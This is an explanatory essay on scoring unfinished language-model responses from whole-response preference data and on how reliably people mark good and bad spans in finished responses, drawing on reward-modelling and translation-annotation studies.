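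## Can judgements of whole responses be turned into scores for their beginnings?

Almost all existing preference data concern finished responses, so researchers who need scores for unfinished text usually calculate them from whole-response judgements instead of collecting new judgements. Several methods work fairly well. But most of the resulting scores are forecasts of how a response will turn out, so they depend on who or what writes the rest.

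### Why a prefix can have any score

Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model trained only on complete responses may give prefixes any scores whatsoever. This is their Theorem 1. The proof splits the score of a prefix into one reward per token:

r(x, y₁, …, yₜ) = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ

Preferences between complete responses only provide information about the sum of the token rewards. Suppose a three-token response should score 4. Token rewards of 4, 0 and 0 give that total, as do 0, 0 and 4, or −10, 20 and −6. The training penalty is the same in each case, but the first token on its own scores 4, 0 or −10.

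Their example is a reward model that gives zero to every token except the last, which gets the whole score. This model can rank complete responses perfectly. But if it guides generation, it adds zero to the score of every candidate token until the last position, so the language model writes nearly the whole response as if there were no reward model.

The theorem is about what the training data leave undetermined, and it doesn't describe how a typical reward model behaves. A neural network scores prefixes with the same parameters it uses for complete responses, and a prefix that ends in a full stop looks much like a short response, so some of what the model has learned about complete responses should also apply to prefixes.

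In Nikulkov's tests, seven ordinary reward models picked the preferred response in 84–94% of pairs when they scored the complete texts. Their scores at the halfway token picked it in only 48–60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

Other results look better. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a method that drops weak candidates early in reasoning tasks. Scores after 32 tokens correlated at about 0.78 with the full scores, and at more than 0.90 after 64 tokens. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) tested 50 prompts from Anthropic's conversation dataset and also reports that partial scores tracked final scores more closely with each added block of text.

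These correlations can make partial scores look more reliable than they are. If the scores follow a normal distribution, partial scores put about one pair in five in the wrong order at a correlation of 0.78, and about one in seven at 0.90. A correlation across different prompts can also be high simply because a reward model scores answers to some prompts higher than answers to others, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same prompt.

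Rashid and colleagues said partial responses are hard for people to compare, but they did ask two people to compare some. They took 40 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, cut ten pairs to 25% of their length, ten to 50% and ten to 75%, and left ten whole. For each pair, the two people picked the summary that looked more promising to complete, or called a tie. With ties excluded, an ordinary reward model agreed with them on 50% of the pairs cut to 25%, 43% of those cut to 50%, 50% of those cut to 75%, and 80% of the whole pairs. This fits the theorem, but with only ten pairs at each length, none of the percentages is precise. The results also don't show whether the reward model or the people did worse on cut text, because the paper doesn't report how often the two people agreed with each other.

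### Labels that prefixes inherit

Rashid and colleagues address this by training on prefixes as well. Each prefix inherits the label of the response it came from, so the first ten tokens of the preferred response count as better than the first ten of the rejected one. Each prefix length has its own Bradley–Terry penalty. A pair of 100-token responses could supply 100 training pairs, but a random sample of them is enough. On the summaries, the average reward of the guided text rose from 1.64 to 2.36 when the sample of prefix pairs grew from one to two times the size of the original dataset, but it was no higher at three times.

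Their Lemma 2 gives the meaning of the resulting scores. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, two prefixes p and q of the same prompt satisfy

1 / (1 + e^−(r(p) − r(q))) = P(a response that begins with p beats one that begins with q)

If responses that begin with p beat responses that begin with q in seven of ten pairs, the gap between the scores of p and q is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. If they won nine of ten, the gap would be about 2.2.

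A single inherited label can be wrong about the text it labels. In the burn example, response A opens with good advice about cool water, but because A lost, that opening counts as worse than "Burns can be painful". Over many pairs, the opening may still earn a high score if most responses that begin with cool water win. If the people or models who wrote the dataset's responses often went on to recommend butter, the opening will keep a low score. That score correctly predicts how those writers tend to continue, but the model a developer wants to steer may be less likely to recommend butter.

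In practice, a response's first 50 tokens rarely appear anywhere else in the data, so the reward model has to generalise from prefixes that are merely similar. The lemma also has a problem that more data wouldn't solve. Suppose prefix A leads half the time to a response that scores 0 and half the time to one that scores 4, while prefix B always leads to a 2 and prefix C always leads to a 0. A's responses beat B's half the time, so A and B should have equal scores. B's responses beat C's 88% of the time, so with equal scores A's should too, but they win only 74% of the time (50% when A ends badly and 98% when it ends well). No set of scores with one number per prefix fits all three rates, however flexible the reward model is. The equation in Lemma 2 is therefore an approximation, probably least accurate for prefixes that can lead to either good or bad responses.

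According to Theorem 3, the drawback of guiding generation with these scores is that each token comes from the ratio of two different RLHF-trained models, one for prefixes of that length and one for prefixes a token shorter, so the text doesn't match what any single RLHF-trained model would write. The exact calculation for a single model would require summing over every possible ending, which would take far too long.

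On summaries, text guided by inherited labels had an average reward of 2.36, well above the 1.57 for ARGS, which uses an ordinary reward model, and close to the 2.41 for a model trained with PPO. On Anthropic's conversations, the advantage over ARGS was small (−0.88 against −0.97) and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). Six people also compared the method with ARGS on 20 items from another dataset. It won nine, tied ten and lost one.

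### Do the openings deserve their labels?

Xie, Xu and colleagues (*From Outcomes to Processes*, 2025) tested whether the labels that prefixes inherit from whole responses match judgements of the prefixes themselves. They call a reward model score-consistent if, whenever it scores one complete response at least as high as another, it also scores each prefix of the first at least as high as the same-length prefix of the second. They prove that such a model can guide a language model to the highest-scoring response one token at a time.

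Perfect score consistency is an odd goal, though. Suppose "cool water, then cling film" beats a vague answer about burns, and the vague answer beats "cool water, then butter". The first result means the cool-water opening must score at least as high as the vague one, and the second means it must score no higher, so the two openings must have equal scores. With enough variety in the endings, nearly every pair of openings would have to score the same, and the scores would be useless as a guide.

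Xie and colleagues measured agreement on pairs from the Anthropic dataset, with both responses cut at the same point:

| What they compared | At 5 tokens | At 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward models and inherited labels | 57% | 60% |
| Judgements of the prefixes and inherited labels | under 45% | under 65% |
| Ordinary reward models and judgements of the prefixes | over 65% | over 65% |

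The second row uses two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, as stand-ins for people to test whether they can tell from an opening which response will win. The models were told that the answers might be incomplete and that they should choose the better one anyway. Xie and colleagues label these judgements "human preferences", which is easy to misread because no people took part.

The figure of under 45% also doesn't show that the better opening tends to lose, because the paper counts a tie as a mismatch. The prompt told the judges to declare a tie when the two texts were the same, and two responses can easily share their first five tokens ("Sure! Here are some"). If one pair in ten began identically and the judges guessed on all the others, they would match the labels 45% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with five tokens containing almost no information.

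The labels limit how much agreement to expect at 50 tokens, since de Langis and colleagues' annotators matched them only 59% of the time even with complete responses. A judge who matches them in nearly 65% of cases after 50 tokens is therefore not doing badly. Xie and colleagues don't report how often their AI judges matched the labels on complete responses, so we can't tell whether cutting the responses short caused the disagreement.

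Their own method starts with inherited labels and then filters them. They cut each pair of responses at random points, about five on average. A reference reward model, trained on complete responses, scores both prefixes, and the pair stays in the training data only if the winner's prefix gets the higher score. Pairs with a larger gap between the two scores count for more. With p as the Bradley–Terry probability for the size of the gap, the weight is

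w = 1 / H, where H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

A gap of 0.1 gives a weight of 1.4, a gap of 2 gives 2.7 and a gap of 4 gives 11. The pairs on which the reference model is very confident therefore dominate the training.

This filter removes much of the information in the inherited labels. If responses that begin with prefix A beat responses that begin with prefix B in seven of ten comparisons, but the reference model prefers B, the filter drops the seven labels that favour A and keeps the three that favour B. The new model then learns that B is better. The remaining labels always agree with the reference model, so the human judgements only affect how often each pair of prefixes appears in the training data. In the dialogue experiments, the method comes close to training a model with two billion parameters to copy the preferences of one with seven billion.

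The filter and weights do seem to help. GPT-4 compared guided responses with unguided ones for two language models and six versions of reward-guided search. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the filtered and weighted method had a higher rate of wins and ties than the ordinary reward model. Plain inherited labels, without the filter or weights, did worse than the ordinary reward model in 11 of the 12. When Llama-3-8B wrote in chunks of 30 tokens, the rates were 66.0% with the ordinary reward model, 62.0% with plain inherited labels and 70.3% with the full method. One sample from the version with plain labels, a recipe for scrambled eggs, repeated words at the end ("Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve.").

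This finding only partly conflicts with Rashid and colleagues' success with plain inherited labels. Xie and colleagues ran this test on the Anthropic conversations, the dataset on which Rashid and colleagues found no clear improvement over ARGS.

Training for score consistency also produced little consistency. The trained reward models matched the inherited labels in just over 55% of pairs at five tokens and about 65% at 50 tokens. The preferences in those comparisons either depend on later parts of the response or have no basis in the text, because some of the labels are arbitrary.

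### Training on the first 40%

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, report a result that seems to contradict this. They cut every response in several preference datasets to a fixed share of its length, kept the original labels, and trained reward models on the shortened responses. They tested the models on RewardBench, a standard set of 2,985 pairs of complete responses. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model judged correctly.

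| Training dataset | Full text | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 70.00 | 69.92 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 70.18 | 63.55 |
| RLHFlow | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 62.44 | 55.62 |
| SHP | 70.08 | 70.56 | 69.89 | 68.82 | 67.12 |

On the Skywork data, a reward model trained on only the first 40% of each response scored half a point higher than one trained on full responses, a difference too small to mean much on a test of this size. The results for individual categories changed much more. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. People wrote the responses in the SHP dataset, so the pattern isn't just a result of how language models write.

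The results are similar for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Llama-3.1-8B's length-adjusted win rate on a standard test was 21.5% before training. Training on full responses and training on only the first 40% of each response both raised it to 24.9%. Training on only the first quarter did not improve it, leaving it at 21.1%.

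The lengths in the two studies aren't comparable. Xie and colleagues stopped at 50 tokens, whereas Qi and colleagues' 40% cut would keep 200 tokens of a 500-token response, which might include the whole answer and part of the explanation. In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, about whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, each response gives its answer in the first sentence, so a cut at 40% removes only reasoning. If the answer had come last, the same cut would have removed it.

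The tasks also differ. Xie and colleagues asked whether an opening reveals which of two particular responses won. Qi and colleagues asked whether a reward model can learn from thousands of openings and then judge complete responses. Learning can tolerate many more misleading openings. If the better response has the clearer opening in only 60% of pairs, someone who judges a pair by the clarity of its openings will be wrong 40% of the time, but a model trained on 80,000 pairs will still learn that clarity is good.

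In the Skywork data, at least, the first half of a response contains most of the information needed to tell whether it is the preferred one. Nikulkov used this dataset for the ordinary reward models whose halfway scores were close to chance. Other reward models in the same study were trained to predict their final scores at every token, with a further penalty for jumps between neighbouring tokens. The largest of these picked the preferred response in 88.9% of pairs from the first half and 93.6% from the full text, although a model with 1.7 billion parameters managed only 57.6% from the first half. Ordinary training doesn't require a reward model's scores to reflect this information before the end of the response. When a response listing Fibonacci numbers had 10 in place of 8, the score from one of the models trained to predict at every token fell sharply at that number and then partly recovered.

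Qi and colleagues treat their finding as a warning. They argue that current training mostly shapes the first tokens of a response, which they call shallow alignment, and that training on cut responses may raise benchmark scores while moving models further from what people value. The burn response shows how this could happen. If a reward model were trained on only the first 40%, its data would include the cool water and perhaps the advice about rings, but not the butter.

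### Finishing the text and averaging

A more direct way to score a prefix is to find out how it ends. The procedure has three steps:

1. A language model completes the prefix several times. Each completion is a rollout.
2. A reward model scores the finished texts, or a program checks them against a known answer.
3. The average of these scores is the score of the prefix.

If a model completes the clumsy algebra opening ten times and reaches x = 9 in eight of them, the opening scores 0.8. People contribute only their judgements of complete responses, which are used to train the reward model in step 2.

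Averages of a few rollouts are unreliable. For a prefix whose true success rate is p, the standard error with n rollouts is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.13 for the algebra opening. Comparing two prefixes is harder. If one leads to a correct answer 70% of the time and the other 50%, and a researcher samples four rollouts from each, the better prefix will score higher 59% of the time, tie 24% and score lower 17%. The researcher would need about 46 rollouts from each to make the expected gap twice its standard error. With 46 rollouts per prefix, scoring every prefix of one 300-token response would take about two million tokens. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore treats a prefix's chance of success as a hidden quantity, and the sampled continuations as limited evidence about it.

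Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, avoid most of this work by training a separate model, the prefix scorer. A fixed base model writes complete responses, a reward model scores each one, and the prefix scorer learns to predict that final score from every prefix of the response. Training minimises squared error, so the scorer learns to predict the average final score. If half the responses that begin a certain way score 0 and half score 4, it learns to predict 2. One ending per prefix is enough, because the scorer averages over similar prefixes.

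An alternative version doesn't need fresh responses from the base model. The target for each prefix is the average of the scorer's own predictions after one more token, weighted by the base model's probability for each token. Only finished responses get a real reward, which affects the targets for progressively shorter prefixes through these predictions.

The scorer can then guide generation token by token or in blocks. In the block version, the base model generates several continuations of a fixed length, the one with the highest prefix score is kept, and the process repeats. Mudgal and colleagues matched the reward of ordinary best-of-N sampling with as little as a tenth of the candidates. Controlled decoding did less well as a baseline in Rashid and colleagues' experiments. Its average reward on the Reddit summaries was 0.32, compared with 1.57 for ARGS, even though ARGS uses the kind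 of reward model whose weakness Theorem 1 describes.

Rollouts can also supply preference pairs. Feng, Ren and colleagues (2025) did this for translation in *MT-RewardTree*. At each point in a sentence, they took the two tokens that a translation model considered most likely, had the model finish the sentence three times from each, and averaged the scores from an automatic measure of translation quality. The token with the higher average was labelled the better one and added to the shared prefix for the next comparison. Reward models trained on these pairs picked the better of two tokens 66.0% of the time, compared with 57.4% after training on ordinary pairs of whole translations. But the test labels came from the same procedure, so these percentages measure agreement with other rollouts rather than with translators. With only three rollouts per token, some of those labels are probably wrong.

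All of these scores depend on which model completes the text. Rollouts from a much stronger model would give the tidy algebra opening a high score, even though the model that wrote it usually fails to finish it correctly. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) includes the model that continues the text in its definition of the quantity. The survey adds that if a search collects many finished answers and combines them later, the value of one more rollout also depends on the answers already collected.

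It is less clear how much this matters between similar models. Rashid and colleagues criticise controlled decoding because each new language model needs a new scorer, trained on that model's rollouts. Mudgal and colleagues report that their scorer also worked on a different base model without further training. Both can be right if the two base models tend to finish the same openings in similar ways. A scorer would be more likely to fail on a model that had learned to check its work and correct its mistakes.

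Rollouts don't provide an opinion of the text itself, and a rude or muddled opening gets a good score if the finished responses do.

### Splitting up the final score

It is also possible to divide a response's score among its tokens or sentences. DPO does this automatically. It treats the language model as its own reward model, with a score for each response that depends on how much more likely the response has become since training began. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and each token has a reward of

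rₜ = β log( π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / ρ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

Here π is the trained model, ρ is the original model and β is a constant. Suppose the original model gave "butter" a probability of 0.5 after "then cover it with", and the trained model gives it 0.05. With β = 0.1, the reward for "butter" is 0.1 × ln(0.1), or −0.23. If the probability of "cling" rose from 0.3 to 0.75, its reward is +0.09.

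Adding up the rewards so far gives a score for the prefix, and this score isn't arbitrary in the way Theorem 1 describes. The probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1, so the scores of the complete responses determine the scores of the prefixes. As Feng and colleagues show, the prefix score equals

β log E[ e^(r/β) ]

where r is the score of the finished response and the average runs over the endings that the original model would write. This kind of average leans heavily towards the best endings. If a prefix leads equally often to a score of 0 and a score of 1, an ordinary average is 0.5, but with β = 0.1 this formula gives 0.93. DPO's prefix scores therefore lie somewhere between a forecast for the original model and a forecast for an ideal writer.

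Their quality is also limited by the training. In Nikulkov's comparison, models trained in the style of DPO picked the preferred response from its first half in 74–80% of pairs, far more often than ordinary reward models did. On complete responses, they picked correctly in only 78–84% of pairs, less often than the ordinary models did at every model size.

Where the reward falls in a response can also shift during training. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which uses a variant of DPO, tracked the gap between chosen and rejected responses prefix by prefix. The gap was largest in the middle and late prefixes at first, then moved earlier, and ended up concentrated in the last part of the response. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, found that a DPO-trained model differed from its starting point mainly in the early tokens. The findings may differ because the 2026 paper describes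 reasoning, where the answer tends to come at the end. A token's reward partly reflects the stage of training, so it doesn't establish what annotators liked.

Another approach uses attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a network draws on each earlier token when it computes its output. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 method by Chan and colleagues that divides a reward model's final score among the tokens in proportion to these weights. The method needs no extra training. But attention weights are never negative, so every token gets a share with the same sign as the total. If the burn response scores −2 overall, its advice about cool water can get a smaller penalty than its advice about butter, but not a positive score.

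Qiu, Li and colleagues' own model works with sentences. A sentence's score is the change it makes to the reward model's output:

score of sentence k = r(text up to the end of k) − r(text up to the end of k − 1)

The response's score is a weighted sum of these differences, and the model learns the weights along with its other parameters from ordinary whole-response preferences. The weights have to vary, because if they were all equal, the intermediate outputs would cancel and leave only the final output minus the starting one. The model would then be an ordinary reward model, with nothing to determine the intermediate scores.

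The sentence-level model was 2.7% more accurate than an ordinary reward model on RewardBench. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, a language model trained with its sentence scores beat one trained with ordinary whole-response scores in 58.5% of comparisons, but only 51.4% after a correction for length. The researchers also calculated sentence scores from an ordinary reward model by the same subtraction, without retraining it. The language model trained on those scores lost 76.5% of comparisons with the one trained on the sentence-level model's scores, or 59.5% after the correction. This is some of the better practical evidence for Theorem 1, since the two sets of sentence scores came from the same formula and differed mainly in how the reward model had been trained.

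The same paper asserts that token-level preferences are "highly challenging" for human annotators, because a single token often has no clear meaning. No measurement supports this claim or Rashid and colleagues' remark about partial sequences. The claim about tokens is more plausible, though, because few people could say whether the word "it" in "then cover it with" deserves praise. The researchers chose sentences partly because they think people judge an essay piece by piece and then combine the results. If so, people might be able to label the pieces directly.

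## Can people mark the good and bad parts of a finished response instead?

People can mark passages in finished responses, and the marks can help train better models. But two people reading the same response rarely mark exactly the same passages. They agree much more when the text is already divided into sentences or clauses and they answer one narrow question about each.

Annotators usually give a reason for each mark as well, often chosen from a list. Someone who highlights "10:65" in the train example might tick "factually wrong".

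### What a mark measures

An annotator who marks spans of a finished response doesn't have to guess how it ends or who will write the rest. If the tidy algebra solution ends with x = 29, the annotator can trace the wrong answer back to the wrong sign in the first line.

The value of a prefix is an average over all the endings that a given writer might produce. An annotator marking a finished response has seen only one of those endings, so the marks don't measure that value. Suppose the model corrects its sign error this time, writing "Correction: that should be +10", and reaches x = 9. An annotator might mark the error as bad and the correction as good, but neither mark would show that this opening leads to a wrong answer nine times out of ten.

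People who know how a response ends can also blame the wrong step. If a solution to √(x + 6) = x ends with the false answer x = −2, someone might mark the line that squared both sides as bad, even though that line was valid and the mistake was not checking the answer at the end.

A mark is more like a reward for a passage, which is one term in the partial return, than a prediction of how the response will turn out. Marks therefore suit PPO, because its critic can learn the value of each prefix from rewards placed along the response. They are less suited to guiding a model as it writes, because that requires scoring unfinished text.

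### Three kinds of error

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk mark errors in answers to factual questions. The answers came from T5-large, a small model by today's standards, and the workers checked them against passages from Wikipedia. For 300 of the answers, two workers did the marking independently. They rarely chose the same boundaries, but they usually agreed on whether a larger unit of text contained an error. The researchers therefore gave each type of error its own unit:

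| Type of error | Unit | Agreement | Approximate kappa | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, between commas or semicolons | 83% | 0.66 | 0.3 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92% | At most 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The kappas are rough estimates, which assume that errors were as common in these 300 answers as in the rest of the data.

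Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each type of error. The models for relevance and facts give +1 to a unit without an error and −1 to a unit with one. The completeness model gives the whole answer a single score. Before the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the reward for token t is

rₜ = 0.3 R₁ + 0.5 R₂ + 0.3 R₃

where R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the scores for relevance, facts and completeness. Each is zero except at the last token of its unit. Suppose an answer has two sentences without commas, both relevant, but the second is false. The first earns 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 and the second earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, plus 0.3 times the completeness score at the end.

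The developer chooses the weights. When Wu and colleagues raised the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4, answers became about a third shorter, and also less complete and less accurate. The developer can't tell from the workers' marks which of these models is better.

The reward models for relevance and facts process the whole answer before scoring any part of it, so their scores, like the workers' judgments, can depend on text that comes later. They would need separate testing before being used on unfinished text.

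For comparison, the researchers trained another model on the same workers' overall preferences. Each task took about six minutes per question, but in that time a worker marked one answer or compared four, which gives six pairs of answers.

Human judges then evaluated both models on 200 questions. The model trained on marks made fewer of both kinds of error that the judges marked. Its answer was more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01). Overall, judges preferred its answer in 30.5% of cases and the other model's in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. That difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.3), so the evidence that training on marks produced better answers overall is weak.

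Wu and colleagues also argue that specific judgements are less ambiguous than overall ones, because their completeness model predicted 70.9% of comparisons correctly and their preference model only 57.2%. Comparing the two figures isn't quite fair, since a program built the completeness pairs by applying a fixed rule to workers' corrected answers, and a fixed rule is easier to learn than people's choices.

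In a separate experiment on toxic language, they scored each sentence by how much it changed the output of an automatic toxicity detector. Training on these scores reduced toxicity to 0.081, compared with 0.130 when training used a single score at the end of each response. This supports giving rewards more often, but no people marked text in this experiment.

### Turning marks into edits

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) used marks to improve the responses themselves. They collected reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers, and had GPT-4.1 write demanding questions about them. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, wrote two responses to each question. Four annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked, ticked reasons such as "it's too wordy", and then chose the better response.

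Across 277 responses, the annotators marked 1,303 disliked passages but only 145 liked ones, or about 4.7 and 0.5 per response. All four annotators worked on the same 100 items. Their agreement on the overall choice (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.47, similar to the figure for Ouyang and colleagues' contractors. The paper reports "negligible" agreement on exact spans and on the reasons for them, but gives no number.

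The full task took 455 seconds per pair of responses, compared with 419 seconds for a choice alone. The extra 36 seconds covered about ten marks and the reasons for them, or less than four seconds per mark. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that people already have to think through the strengths and weaknesses of long responses before they can choose. If so, marking mostly records thinking people would have done anyway.

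The marks reach the training data through these steps:

1. Llama receives its original response, one annotator's marks and reasons, and the source document.
2. It rewrites the response to fix one disliked passage, then rewrites the result to fix the next, and so on.
3. Each version forms a preference pair with the version before it, and the newer one counts as better.

A response with five disliked passages therefore yields five pairs. The researchers trained Llama on these pairs and on several alternatives. Four people then made 263 comparisons between the resulting models' responses to 40 new prompts, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%. The intervals in the table are for each model's rating difference from the best model.

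| Training data | Elo, human judges | 95% interval | Elo, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Final rewrites, as examples to imitate | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Original and final rewrite | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Single edits, reduced to 277 pairs | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
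| All 1,303 single edits | 1634 | (best) | 1629 |

The best model led the model trained on ordinary preference pairs by 169 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 73%. The interval runs from 51% to 81%, so the advantage could be tiny based on the human judgments alone. The AI judge made 2,898 comparisons and found a larger and much more certain lead. Neither the human judges nor the AI judge clearly separated the top three methods, so there is little evidence that learning from each edit separately is better than learning from the original and the final rewrite.

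### How can marks that don't match be useful?

Two annotators can mark different passages of a response and both be right. In the burn example, one might mark the advice about butter, and the other might mark the sentence about cling film because it doesn't say how long to keep the burn covered. Fixing either passage improves the response. By contrast, when two annotators choose opposite responses, their labels contradict each other, and training on both achieves little.

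CH-Wang and colleagues defend their data in much the same way. The instructions didn't ask annotators to mark every fault, so an annotator who left a passage unmarked didn't necessarily approve of it. Annotators might accept as reasonable many marks that they didn't make themselves, but the researchers didn't check this with their annotators.

There is good evidence that people can do this in translation, where professionals have marked errors for years. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators saw the errors a colleague had marked and could keep, change, delete or add marks. They kept 62–67% of the marks unchanged, edited 12–13%, deleted 21–25%, and added new marks equal to 55–59% of the original number. When two translators marked the same text independently, their marks overlapped much less, with an F1 score of only 0.31 to 0.35 on a scale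 from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The score counted characters and gave half credit when the two disagreed about an error's severity.

Some of the translators trusted the marks they were shown too much. Riley and colleagues planted false errors among the marks, and the translators kept 13% of them in one language pair and 25% in the other. One translator kept 79%. Even so, people accept many more of each other's marks than they would have made themselves. The share of marks they deleted, about one in five or one in four, is a better measure of real disagreement. That share could well be higher for matters of taste than for translation errors.

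Annotators also miss errors they marked before. When translators in the same study reviewed their own earlier marks, they kept 81–83% of them and added another 30–41%. In *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), annotators marked the same translations again from scratch two months later, and only 29.3% of the errors had an overlapping mark from the same person. The two studies used different people and texts, but the contrast suggests that people recognise an error far more reliably than they find it again.

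Hurried annotators miss more errors. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, had professional translators check English–Russian translations without time pressure. They spent a median of 6.31 minutes on each passage and marked 4.66 errors on average. In the standard evaluation campaign, annotators had spent 34 seconds and marked 0.65. The translators also found more major errors, 1.74 per passage compared with 0.22. They used a more detailed method, but a third group followed nearly the same procedure as the campaign, took 2.46 minutes and marked 3.34 errors. Who annotates and how much time they have therefore seem to matter more than the method.

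Faults that workers overlook do more harm in Wu and colleagues' approach than in CH-Wang and colleagues'. In CH-Wang and colleagues' approach, Llama isn't told to fix unmarked passages when it rewrites a response, so an overlooked fault mostly stays as it was. Wu and colleagues' reward models instead learn that an unmarked sentence has "no error". If 30% of sentences contain a false claim and workers notice 60% of these, then 12 of every 82 sentences labeled "no error", or about 15%, are mislabeled.

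### The same fault, marked differently

Exact agreement is also a very strict test. *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (Al Sikaiti and Kochmar, 2026) gives an example from a study in which four annotators marked writing problems in research papers. One sentence begins "In contrast to most prior work" but cites none of that work. All four annotators noticed this, but two marked only the opening phrase (one included the comma after it) and two marked the whole 21-word sentence.

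Only one of the six possible pairs of annotators made identical marks: the two who marked the whole sentence. The marks of the two who chose the phrase differ by a comma. The phrase and the sentence share six of 21 words, or 29%. Al Sikaiti and Kochmar require at least 50% overlap when they check a model's marks against the correct ones, so the short mark would count as a complete miss under their rule.

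Annotators were instructed to mark only the phrase if it was a self-contained mention, such as the name of a model, and to mark the full sentence otherwise. Even with this rule, they split two against two. In another example, three annotators marked "multilingual BERT" as lacking a citation and the fourth marked nothing, which could be an oversight or a disagreement.

The choice of statistic also affects which problems seem hardest to mark. For passages with unclear connections between cited papers, agreement was 0.69 when measured by overlapping spans but 0.33 by Cohen's kappa on individual tokens. For badly formatted citations, the figures were 0.49 and 0.83. All four figures come from only ten papers.

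Differences in where annotators start and end a highlight probably have little effect on CH-Wang and colleagues' results. Llama also receives the reason for each highlight and may change text outside it, so it would probably make a similar edit whether the annotator highlighted a phrase or the whole sentence. The preference pairs don't include the exact boundaries.

Opposite reasons are a more serious problem. The list of complaints includes both "it's too wordy" and "it lacks depth or useful detail". If two annotators chose these for the same paragraph, Llama would shorten it for one and expand it for the other, and the two pairs would contradict each other. The researchers don't report how often this happened. A simple way to find out would be to show annotators one another's marks, as Riley and colleagues did.

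### How much does the rewriting contribute?

The success of CH-Wang and colleagues' method doesn't prove that the marks were good, because Llama might have improved the responses without any marks, or with marks in random places. The researchers didn't test either possibility. They mention marks from a language model as an idea for later work. Until someone runs such a comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain over ordinary preference pairs came from the human marks.

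The gain seems to come from comparing an original response with its revision, not from having better text to copy, since a model trained to imitate the final rewrites scored no higher than the original Llama. Two sampled responses usually differ in many ways, some of them irrelevant, while an edit changes little apart from the fault. But training with ordinary DPO could break down completely on such similar pairs, so the researchers used a variant designed for small differences.

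It is also unclear in what order Llama made the edits. In the main text, they run from left to right, but in the appendix, the disliked passages are numbered at random and Llama follows the numbers. The order matters for interpreting one result: with the AI judge, pairs made from the first edit scored 1435, while an equal number of pairs from all stages scored 1602. Variety could explain this gap if the edits ran from left to right, because the first ones would all concern the early parts of responses. If the order was random, the first edits would have been about as varied as the others, so the gap would need another explanation.

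Nobody checked that each edit was an improvement either. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that a half-revised response might be inconsistent in style and therefore worse than the original. Training can still work with some bad pairs, as it did with Ziegler and colleagues' noisy labels, if most edits are improvements.

### Do smaller units make people agree more?

Asking annotators for more detail doesn't by itself make them agree more. Translation researchers have two main ways of marking errors. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark each error and give it a category and a severity, and a formula turns these into a score. In error span annotation, they mark only each error's location and severity, then score the passage themselves from 0 to 100.

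Kocmi and colleagues introduced the simpler method and compared the two. Scores from different groups of annotators had a correlation of 0.482 when they used the simpler method and 0.281 when they used MQM, although the MQM groups also used different software. The simpler method took a median of 34 seconds per passage, compared with 49 for MQM. The annotators' own scores also matched a separate set of expert evaluations better than scores calculated from their marks did. Marking a passage seems to help people reach an overall judgement, but a score calculated from the marks is a poor replacement for that judgement.

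The newest results are no more encouraging. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) measured how well human annotators' marks matched in two public datasets, counting two marks as a match if they shared even one character.

| Agreement between people (F1) | MQM, 2023 data | Error span annotation, 2025 data |
|---|---|---|
| Marks that overlap at all | 0.51 | 0.45 |
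| Overlap in characters | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Passages with no errors | 0.10 | 0.47 |

Differences over commas therefore explain only part of the low agreement, since about half the marks have no counterpart. People agreed more about major errors than minor ones. With MQM, they hardly ever agreed that a passage was free of errors, probably because the passages were long and somebody could always find a small fault. The datasets cover different languages and texts, so the columns aren't a clean comparison of the two methods.

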